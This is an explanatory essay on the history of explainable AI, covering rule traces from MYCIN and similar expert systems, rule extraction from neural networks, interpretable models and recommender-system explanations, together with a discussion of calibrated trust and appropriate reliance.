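# How explanations of machine decisions moved from rules for domain experts to visual and factual explanations for lay users

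## What changed, and what it means to trust a system appropriately

An explanation of a machine decision is information that comes with a computer system's output and helps a person see why the system produced it. Programmers have built explanations into their systems since the 1970s, and the research field that studies them is now called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) point out in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* that researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation and what makes one good. The early explanations went mostly to specialists and to the engineers who built the systems, and they consisted of the rules that a program had applied. Many later ones go to people with no technical training and take forms such as a highlighted photograph or a chart of other people's ratings.

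A hypothetical program examines photographs of moles and advises that a doctor should look at one of them. A dermatologist who asks why could get a rule to refer any patient whose mole is asymmetrical, has a ragged border and measures more than six millimetres across. The patient who asks why could get a picture of her mole with the ragged edge highlighted. Next to it would be four similar moles from the program's records, three of which turned out to be melanoma, a skin cancer.

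Both people get the same advice, but they can use the explanation differently. The dermatologist can check the rule against what she knows about skin and notice that a condition is missing. The mole's owner can't do that, but she can look at the four moles and judge whether they resemble her own.

### Audience, content and form

The dermatologist's explanation and the phone owner's differ in audience, content and form. The dermatologist is a domain expert, a specialist in the subject of the decision who need not know how the program works. The phone owner is a lay user, with no training in the subject or in machine learning. The dermatologist gets a general rule that covers any mole, stated in words, while the phone owner gets particular facts about this mole and a few others, shown in a picture.

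Explanations changed in two ways, from sentences to pictures and from conditions to cases, though the history is easily told as a single change. If the phone owner decides better with her picture than she would have with the rule, it may be because pictures are easier to read than sentences, or because cases are easier to grasp than conditions. Only a comparison that changes one and keeps the other fixed could show which.

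Such comparisons are possible because content and form vary independently. Confalonieri and colleagues describe systems that fill all four combinations:

| | In words | As a picture |
|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides* | Trepan, an algorithm of 1995: a tree diagram of the tests that lead to a prediction of diabetes risk |
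| **Particular fact** | An online shop: customers who bought this item also bought these others | A recommender system: a chart of the ratings that similar users gave the item |

The drawn rule is probably the least familiar of these. Trepan feeds cases to a trained neural network, whose inner workings are hard for anyone to read, and uses the network's answers to grow a tree that imitates it. Each fork has a test, such as whether at least two of three listed conditions hold, and a case goes left or right depending on the result. A reader who follows the branches from top to bottom is reading an if-then rule in the form of a diagram.

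The kind of picture also matters. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed people the same known leaves as photographs and as charts of measured features, and one format worked better than the other.

Some explanations have features of both rules and facts. Anchors, a 2018 method, produces an if-then rule that holds only for one output and cases close to it. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Confalonieri and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. This is a fact about one person, but it also suggests a threshold that other applicants might face.

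The change from rules for experts to pictures and facts for lay users is a fairly uneven tendency. Researchers kept extracting rules and trees from neural networks long after the early medical programs had gone out of fashion, and Anchors, a rule-based method, dates from the same period as the highlighted images. The audience did not shift entirely to lay users, either. According to Confalonieri and colleagues, researchers long overlooked whether lay people could understand explanations. They also cite a 2020 finding that most explanation tools in use served machine learning engineers who were debugging their own models.

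The engineers show why the word "expert" needs a close look. Yang and colleagues divided their participants into experts and non-experts. The task was botanical, but they defined experts as people with a background in data analysis or machine learning, so a botanist without that background would have counted as a non-expert. They also note that a system's end users may well be domain experts who cannot follow how the algorithm works.

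### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Researchers have often judged explanations by whether people come to trust the system more. But "trust" can mean a feeling or a way of behaving, and a person can have one without the other. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work draws on heavily, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. It uses "reliance" for what the person then does.

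In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it.

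Madsen and Gregor, who published a questionnaire on human-computer trust in 2000, defined trust as the extent to which a person is confident in a decision aid's advice and actions and is willing to act on them. Yang and colleagues adopted this definition. The questionnaire covers both feelings and judgements about the system, and feelings were the strongest indicators of trust, according to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short summary of the questionnaire. This is a reason to be careful with trust scores, because a person can feel warmly towards a program and still be wrong to follow it in a particular case.

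The worry that people follow machines too much or too little is older than the classifiers of the 2010s. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures their usual names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and they thought false alarms a common cause: designers set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, most of its warnings come to nothing, and the operators stop listening. (They had a third term, abuse, for managers and designers who automate a job without regard for the people left to run it.)

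Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

Their remedy was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. They called trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the machine's capability. Someone whose trust barely changes, whether the machine is at its best or its worst, has poor resolution even if their average level of trust is about right.

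What Lee and See did not supply was a definition of appropriate reliance, although the phrase stands in their subtitle. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, notes that they gave only examples of the inappropriate kind and that later definitions vary. A common one comes down to a count. Yang and colleagues ask two things about every decision, whether the output was right and whether the user followed it:

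| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **User does not follow it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Their labels are appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. But each cell describes what a person did, regardless of how she felt about it, so "reliance" is more exact.

### One hundred outputs and three users

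An invented example shows why this table matters. A system produces 100 outputs, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Three people each review all 100 and decide whether to follow each one. A decision is good if it follows a right output or rejects a wrong one.

| | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Outputs followed in all | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 65 | 15 | 80 | 65 + 10 = 75 |
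| User B | 70 | 22 | 92 | 70 + 3 = 73 |
| User C | 70 | 5 | 75 | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| Always follow | 75 | 25 | 100 | 75 + 0 = 75 |

Of the three users, B relies on the system most and makes the worst decisions. A researcher who measured only how often people follow the system's advice would rank B highest, and would count an explanation as a success if it made someone like C behave like B.

User A rejected 20 outputs, of which 10 were wrong and 10 were right, so A did no better than by following every output. The gain over always following the system equals the number of wrong outputs rejected minus the number of right outputs rejected. This is 10 − 10 = 0 for A, 3 − 5 = −2 for B, and 20 − 5 = 15 for C. A rejected 12 more outputs than B, but A's gain is only two higher. By this measure, an explanation improves decisions only if it increases the difference between wrong and right outputs rejected.

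Getting the overall level of reliance right isn't enough. C follows 75 of 100 outputs, which happens to match the system's accuracy, but someone who followed 75 at random would match it too. On average, that person would follow 56.25 of the right outputs and reject 6.25 of the wrong ones, making 62.5 good decisions, compared with 75 for someone who always followed the system. C does better because C can usually tell which outputs are bad, an ability close to what Lee and See call resolution, applied to single outputs.

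This also gets harder as systems improve. If 95 of 100 outputs are right, a user who rejects all five wrong ones but also six right ones does worse than one who accepts everything.

The count also treats all errors alike, though they are rarely equally serious. A phone owner who follows a wrong warning about her mole loses an afternoon at the clinic, but she may die if she ignores a correct one. Different outputs of the same system can also deserve different treatment. *Explain To Decide* mentions a device that tells friendly soldiers from enemies. Its users need to judge "friendly" and "unknown" readings separately, because "unknown" does not establish that the soldier is a friend.

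A more technical complaint is that the four cells don't record what the person would have decided alone. If the dermatologist follows a right output, she may have learned from it, or she may have already reached the same view. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer measure to separate these cases. The person answers first, then sees the system's output, and may then revise. The measure counts only cases where the person's first answer differs from the system's output. One figure is how often people give up a wrong answer for a right output, and the other is how often they keep a right answer despite a wrong output.

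The field hasn't settled on either approach. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten used the simple count, ten used the measure from Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the machine's influence on the person did good or harm. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay users or crowd workers, so their findings about reliance apply to domain experts only with some caution. In about half, the researchers acknowledged that they had recruited lay people for tasks in which they lacked expertise or a stake.

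All these measures depend on someone knowing the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, points out that personal and moral questions may not have a single correct answer. If a man asks a chatbot whether to move back to the town where his aging mother lives, he can follow or reject the advice, but nobody can say whether his choice shows appropriate trust.

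## 1970s to 1990s: rules that specialists could read and check

The best-known explanations of the 1970s came from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built to advise physicians on infections. A physician at a terminal answered some fifty questions about a patient and received a list of the organisms probably responsible and a drug to treat them. In one sample session, the patient was a 55-year-old man with an unidentified organism in his blood. MYCIN listed four likely organisms and recommended ten days of gentamicin to cover all four.

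MYCIN was an expert system. Its builders wrote down specialists' knowledge as separate statements, then wrote a general program to apply them. This made explanation fairly easy, because the program could show a physician the statements it had used to reach a conclusion.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the collection grew to about 500 statements, which programmers call production rules. Each links a list of conditions to a conclusion. The *Bacteroides* rule has three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen). If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a kind of bacterium common in the gut.

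The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1. A factor of 1 stands for certainty that a statement is true, and −1 for certainty that it is false. Facts about the patient have certainty factors too, since a laboratory result may be doubtful. To apply a rule, MYCIN takes the lowest factor among the conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own. Suppose the stain and the shape are certain, but the evidence that the organism is anaerobic reaches only 0.8. The factor for *Bacteroides* is then

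0.6 × min(1, 1, 0.8) = 0.48.

If a second rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.5, it closes half of the remaining distance to certainty:

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

A physician could easily read these numbers and still misunderstand them, because they look like probabilities but don't behave like them. In one session that van Melle prints, a single organism has a factor of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*. The organism can't be both, so probabilities for the two couldn't add up to 1.44. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that in many rules the factor also mixed how likely a cause was with how much it mattered to consider that cause when choosing a drug.

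MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. If the goal is to identify an organism, the program fetches the rules that draw conclusions about identity, including the *Bacteroides* rule. That rule depends on the result of the stain, so finding that result becomes a new goal, which may have its own rules. When no rule can supply a fact, the program asks the physician. If she doesn't know, it drops the rule.

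The program avoids asking her some pointless questions in two ways. It skips any rule with a condition it has already found false, so it won't pursue the *Bacteroides* rule for a round organism. Before asking a question, it looks for a chain of rules that answers it with certainty. For example, it can use the rule that a male patient is not pregnant.

### Asking WHY and HOW

MYCIN asked a question only when a rule required the answer, so it could always explain why it asked. A physician who did not see the point of a question could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital.

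When the physician first enters WHY, the program shows the current rule and separates the conditions already established from those still open. In this case, it has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY shows that the family matters because it helps to identify the organism, which is the next goal up. The physician can repeat the command until they reach the top goal.

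HOW goes down the chain of reasoning. The physician picks a numbered statement from the explanation, and the system shows what established it. For the facultative condition, it shows a rule that gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. For the stain, it shows that the physician supplied the result herself in answer to question 11.

To produce these replies, MYCIN records each session as a tree. Each goal is stored with the rules that the program tried, whether they succeeded and, if not, why they failed. When a rule creates a new goal, that goal goes below the rule. MYCIN moves up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW.

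The English came from templates. Rule authors built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a pattern for turning it into a phrase, so no one had to write an English version of a new rule. The explanations also had high fidelity, because they were translations of the code that had run.

Physicians could also ask questions in simple English. One user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program cited a rule that could have pointed to streptococcus but didn't apply because it required a round organism, and this one wasn't round. Confalonieri and colleagues report from later psychological research that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and MYCIN could already answer some questions of that kind.

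### Who read the traces

MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts how Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's original developer, added a command called RULE to help him find errors. It displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician. Randall Davis, who joined later, turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

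The group was also encouraged by a 1973 essay by Gorry, who was working on a kidney disease program at MIT. Gorry argued that to improve a program, experts needed to see the steps of its deductions so that they could correct them. MYCIN's builders applied this idea to its maintenance. A specialist who disagreed with a conclusion could trace it to the rules responsible and then propose a new rule. The new rule could repair the error only if all its conditions held for the patient in question, so the program could start by checking that they did.

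The team hoped practising physicians would read MYCIN's traces, but the system never entered routine clinical use. Confalonieri and colleagues say that traces of this kind mainly served knowledge engineers, who turn a specialist's knowledge into rules. The team had good reason to want physicians as readers, since a physician is morally and legally responsible for a treatment and has to understand advice well enough to answer for it. But the chapter also lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation, and predicts that people who find the reasoning sensible in a few test cases will trust the conclusions in new ones. It does not discuss how those people would notice that a new conclusion was wrong.

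Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, asked physicians what they wanted from such programs. Of the 146 who answered, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, from a random sample of 149. They rated 15 demands from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important), including these:

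| A consultation program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable, and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

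Physicians ranked explanation first, well ahead of freedom from error. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were very accurate. They also recommended that programs adapt their explanations to the user's knowledge.

The ratings record what physicians said they wanted, which may differ from what they would have used. The sample was also local. Teach and Shortliffe conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but wrote in their recommendations that they saw no reason to expect a markedly different result nationwide. None of the 15 demands concerned an explanation for the patient. Patients appear in the questionnaire's list of expected effects as people who might blame the computer for mistakes or think less of their doctor.

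### What the rules left out

People with less medical knowledge had difficulty learning from MYCIN's rules. William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. One rule prevented MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither fact appears in the rule. A student who has learned only the rule can't judge whether stained teeth might be acceptable in an emergency.

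The steps between "child" and "no tetracycline" are the same for every patient, so a program that only has to choose drugs doesn't need them, and the specialists weren't careless to leave them out. Clancey also found that physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took.

He didn't think every rule needed a long justification. The *Bacteroides* rule identifies an organism by properties of its class, and pointing that out is enough. The same is true of rules that state a definition or a plain fact. Rules that depend on a causal link are harder to justify, because the reader needs to know something about how the disease or the drug works.

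Other omissions were less visible. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there only because the people who wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics, but on the screen it looked like any other medical evidence. The order of questions could also mislead. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids for no medical reason.

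It is also unclear where a fuller explanation should stop. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something they already know, but his own example shows that a satisfying explanation can be false, which is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by satisfaction. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, yet it still helped students remember a correct rule.

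Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the story of an infection. Its explanation of one rule was that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he regarded such justifications as after-the-fact accounts that helped later readers see why someone had written a rule and how they might improve it. He no longer thought they proved the rule correct.

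### Supplying the reasons

William Swartout of MIT made the same complaint about translated code in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. He argued that a program can work well without any record of the reasons behind its steps, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing why it contains baking powder.

His test case was a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. An older version could describe its steps. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, added myxedema to one list and removed it from another. These statements were accurate, but most described only the program's internal bookkeeping. They did not clearly state that the program would lower the dose, or explain why.

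In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run this program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some questions were about method, and some were about the meaning of words, such as whether "stable" kidney function could include kidneys that were stably abnormal. Others asked for a kind of justification that the older program could not give, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

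His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program and recorded why it wrote each part. XPLAIN started with facts about causes and general principles of treatment. One fact was that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker. One principle was that if a finding makes a drug's harmful effects worse, the program should check for it and reduce the dose. XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts, found that it applied to low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each.

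When a physician asked why the program needed a potassium reading, XPLAIN traced the check back to the principle behind it. It explained that low potassium and digitalis can both cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low, to guard against digitalis poisoning. If she then asked about calcium, the answer was shorter because XPLAIN kept a record of what it had already explained.

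This explanation is much better than the list of bookkeeping steps. But Swartout's trials of the old program were informal and he did not formally analyse them, and he reported no test of whether physicians made better decisions with the new one. XPLAIN covered only three of the factors that increase sensitivity to digitalis, and it worked only for programs that a computer could write from principles.

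Other researchers tried to fit the explanation to its reader. Jerry Wallis, in the Stanford group, built a prototype that rated the complexity of each rule and concept, and used the ratings to choose which steps to show a person with a given level of expertise. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its end users.

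Rex, an explanation system, left the expert system as it was and composed a separate account afterwards. In one example, the expert system diagnoses a concrete dam under excessive load. Rex presents the case as a causal story: soil has washed out from under the dam and broken the drainage pipes, so water drains too slowly, pressure builds up beneath the dam, and the dam slides downstream. The expert system may have considered these steps in a different order.

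Rex's account is easier to follow than a list of rules, but the reader can no longer assume that it matches what the program did, because a story composed afterwards may leave out a step that mattered. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that lay users might prefer a less accurate explanation that they can understand, while experts might want a more precise one. That seems plausible, but a less accurate explanation could be a problem for a user who needs to find out whether a particular conclusion is wrong.

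### What happened when people used them

Researchers had argued about explanations for about twenty years before they had much experimental evidence from users. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The auditors could see a trace of the reasoning, a justification of the knowledge behind it, or an account of the system's overall strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to them, and justifications had the largest effect.

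This supports Swartout and Clancey, since specialists responded best to the kind of reasons that MYCIN's rules had omitted. But the experiment included only 20 auditors, and it measured how much they believed the system's conclusions, not whether they became better at telling right conclusions from wrong ones.

Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the experiments of this period in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*. They found that people turn to explanations when something surprises them, when they want to learn, or when they lack knowledge that the task requires. Well-designed explanations improved users' performance, learning and opinions of the system. But people tended to ignore explanations that took too much effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing them automatically or behind a link, whereas MYCIN's users had to type a command for each step up the chain of reasoning.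 They also recommended fitting explanations to the case at hand.

### Rules that a computer learned

Writing rules by hand was slow. A specialist stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into LISP, which worked only if the specialist could put what she knew into words. Machine learning programs could avoid this by finding rules in past cases, but no one had written those rules with a reader in mind.

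In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), Ryszard Michalski proposed requiring the results of machine learning to resemble the descriptions a human expert might give after studying the same cases. He wanted readers to be able to understand each part as a single piece of information and put it into ordinary language.

In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), Donald Michie set out three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if it predicts better after seeing more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion adds that a person must be able to use the result, which can only be tested by an experiment with people. A printout of 500 correct rules could meet the strong criterion even if it were too long for anyone to use.

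Neural networks, which became popular again in the late 1980s, usually met only the weak criterion. A trained network stores what it has learned in many numbers, which may mean nothing individually. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik tried to extract something readable from a network with Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate the network. They described it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

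Trepan treats the network as an oracle, which gives outputs without showing how it produced them. It can query the network with the original training cases and with artificial cases generated to resemble them. The artificial cases are useful lower in the tree, where few real cases remain and a conventional algorithm would have to choose its tests based on little data.

At each fork, Trepan searches for the test that best separates the network's answers. Some of its tests are "m-of-n" tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". Written with "and" and "or", a two-of-three test needs three combinations, and a five-of-ten test needs 252. The m-of-n form is much shorter, though a reader may still have to work to see what a five-of-ten test implies.

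Trepan first expands the branch where doing so could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. For each unfinished branch, it estimates the share of all cases that reach it and multiplies this by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40% of cases reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 20% of them, that branch scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If 10% reach another and the two disagree on half of them, it scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so Trepan expands the first branch. A limit on the tree's size keeps it readable.

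Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of new cases on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. It ranged from about 86% to 96% on four problems, including heart disease diagnosis. A tree with high fidelity can still be inaccurate, because it can copy the network's mistakes. Even at 96% fidelity, the tree's path leads to a different answer from the network's in four of every hundred cases.

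Specialists' acceptance of learned rules doesn't depend only on whether the rules are right. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, studied rules for two problems, including screening for dementia. A learning program may produce a rule that fits the data but counts a wrong answer to a memory question as a sign of good health, which no neurologist would want to defend.

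The researchers therefore ran their program with and without a monotonicity constraint, under which a wrong answer could count as evidence for dementia but never against it. The rules produced with the constraint were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them. This is encouraging because the experts used their medical knowledge to judge the rules, much as MYCIN's builders had intended. But experts who prefer rules that agree with what they already believe may reject a surprising rule that is true.

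### Where readable rules ran out

A single rule is easy to read, but 500 rules are more than 500 times as hard to understand because they interact. One rule may supply a fact that another needs or add to its certainty, so a specialist who approves each rule separately may not foresee what they do together. Learned rules often made the problem worse, since a program can keep adding conditions and exceptions to improve its accuracy long after a human author would have given up.

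Photographs raised a more basic difficulty because a rule needs meaningful conditions, such as the shape of an organism or a patient's age. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A dermatologist could read a rule that begins "if the red value of pixel 10,412 is above 0.6", but she could not check it because it doesn't describe any recognisable feature of a mole.

People may not understand even a short rule with meaningful conditions. Thirty years after Michie proposed his ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested it with people in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using a program that learns definitions of relationships from examples. Participants could not work out one such relationship from the examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. Names mattered as well as length, since definitions were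 harder to understand when they contained invented terms with meaningless names.

In a later experiment, reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game with the help of machine-learned rules. The explanations helped when the rules were simple enough for people to hold in mind and apply, but people given rules too complex for this did worse than those who had learned without them.

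### Models that are readable by design

By the 2010s many researchers had turned from building readable models to explaining unreadable ones after the fact. Some made a readable copy of a whole model, as Trepan had. Others fitted a simple model around a single prediction, as the LIME method does. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

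Her central argument is that an explanation with perfect fidelity to the original model would make that model unnecessary, because the explanation would itself be a readable model that did the same job. An explanation with less than perfect fidelity is wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which. If it agrees with the model nine times in ten, it misdescribes the tenth. Even when the two agree, the explanation may be misleading because it may use different information to reach the same answer.

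For data that people have already organised into meaningful columns, such as a medical or criminal record, Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Her example is predicting new arrests, for which some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. A rule list found by an algorithm called CORELS had similar accuracy to COMPAS on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if a person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

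A judge can read the list in ten seconds and see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman. She can object to that difference, whereas with a secret score she would have nothing definite to object to. Being easy to read does not make the list a good basis for sentencing.

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts. For photographs and sound, someone first has to find features that a person would recognise, which is a hard research problem. A readable model also doesn't solve the problem of reliance, because a judge who can see the rule may still follow it when she shouldn't.

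The rules don't have to be written as sentences, either. Clancey had found this in 1983 with a MYCIN rule about protein in the spinal fluid. The rule divided protein levels into five ranges, each with its own certainty factors for some or all of four kinds of infection: bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular. He called the printed version formidable, but a graph of it showed a fairly simple relation. An expert summarized it in one sentence, saying that below 40 he thought of a viral infection and above 100 of one of the other three. Clancey's Stanford colleagues expected more work with graphics as screens became cheaper, partly because pictures would save physicians from typing.

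RuleMatrix, which Ming, Qu and Bertini presented in 2018, applies this idea to a whole list of rules. It is meant for domain experts who know little about machine learning. Like Trepan, it runs many cases through a trained classifier and learns rules that imitate the outputs. It then draws the rules as a grid, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature, such as age or blood sugar. A mark in a cell shows which values of the feature the rule requires and how they compare with the values in the data. A physician can scan the blood sugar column to find every rule that uses it, which would be tedious if the rules were written as sentences. Rudin's objection still applies, because the rules in the grid only imitate the classifier.

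More recent tools draw the models themselves. Many problems have hundreds or thousands of small decision trees that predict almost equally well, and newer algorithms can list them. TimberTrek (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) arranges these trees in a circular chart, grouped by the tests they use. A specialist can browse the chart and choose a tree whose conditions make sense to her. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that this choice lets people bring in knowledge missing from the data. For example, a physician might choose a tree that uses a routine blood test over one that relies on an expensive scan.

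## 2000 to 2015: recommender systems and everyday software address consumers

Consumers began to see explanations of machine decisions around 2000, more than a decade before deep learning made the subject popular. Most encountered them in recommender systems, which online shops and film sites use to suggest what a person might like. *The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) described these systems as fast becoming a mainstream feature, citing Amazon's book suggestions and Pandora's personalised radio stations.

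Unlike a physician checking a diagnosis, someone who gets a film recommendation may know little about the subject. But only she can say whether she enjoys the film, and she will know once she has watched it. Researchers can therefore test an explanation simply by checking whether it helps her predict her own opinion. The best-known early study instead measured whether explanations made people want to see the film.

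### How other people's ratings become a recommendation

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's opinion from the opinions of people with similar taste. Suppose Anna and three other people have rated the same three films from 1 to 5, and the others have also seen a fourth:

| | Space film | Love story | Heist film | War film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
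| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| David | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The system first works out how closely each person agrees with Anna. Over the three shared films, Ben's ratings differ from hers by a third of a point on average, Carla's by two thirds, and David's by more than three points. Ben and Carla become Anna's "neighbours". The system ignores David and averages the neighbours' ratings of the war film, which gives (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. Real systems do this with thousands of people, often measure similarity with a correlation, and may give closer neighbours more weight.

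This calculation doesn't use the war film's director, plot, length or any other information about its content, so the system can't offer Anna a condition like the shape of an organism in a MYCIN rule. The prediction relies on only one general assumption, that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again, and that assumption is the same for every film on the site. Ben's rating of 5 and Carla's rating of 4 are specific to this recommendation, so the natural explanation is to show Anna those ratings.

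### Twenty-one explanations for a film

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared 21 explanations in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They asked 78 users of MovieLens, the University of Minnesota's film recommender, to imagine they had a free evening and were considering going to the cinema. Each participant saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. Some explanations used ratings from people with similar tastes, while others mentioned a favourite actor, an award or the system's past accuracy.

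| Explanation | Average likelihood of seeing the film |
|---|---|
| Histogram of neighbours' ratings, grouped into bad, middling and good | 5.25 |
| How often the system had been right for this user | 5.19 |
| Histogram of neighbours' ratings, ungrouped | 5.09 |
| Table of neighbours' ratings | 4.97 |
| No additional information | about 4.5 |
| Complex graph of neighbours' ratings and their similarity to the user | 4.36 |
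| Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

The winning histogram had three bars, which showed how many neighbours had rated the film 1 or 2, how many had rated it 3, and how many had rated it 4 or 5. A viewer could see at a glance that far more neighbours had liked the film than disliked it. Herlocker and colleagues thought the histogram did well because this comparison was simple.

The other results don't show a general advantage for pictures. A single sentence about the system's record did almost as well as the best chart. The table of ratings, which had much the same content as the histograms, scored less than 0.3 points lower, a small gap when individual answers typically varied by more than a point. The most elaborate picture did worse than no explanation.

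The scores probably also depended on how favorable the information in each explanation was. In the explanation about past performance, users read that MovieLens had been right for them 80% of the time. The same kind of explanation with a figure of 55% would presumably have been less persuasive.

In a follow-up study on the site, 86% of survey respondents wanted MovieLens to add explanations. The researchers also tested whether explanations helped people choose films better, but the results were inconclusive. The main experiment could not settle this because it ended when participants said what they would do, so it did not record whether someone who gave the histogram a 7 would have liked the film.

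### Selling a book or describing it

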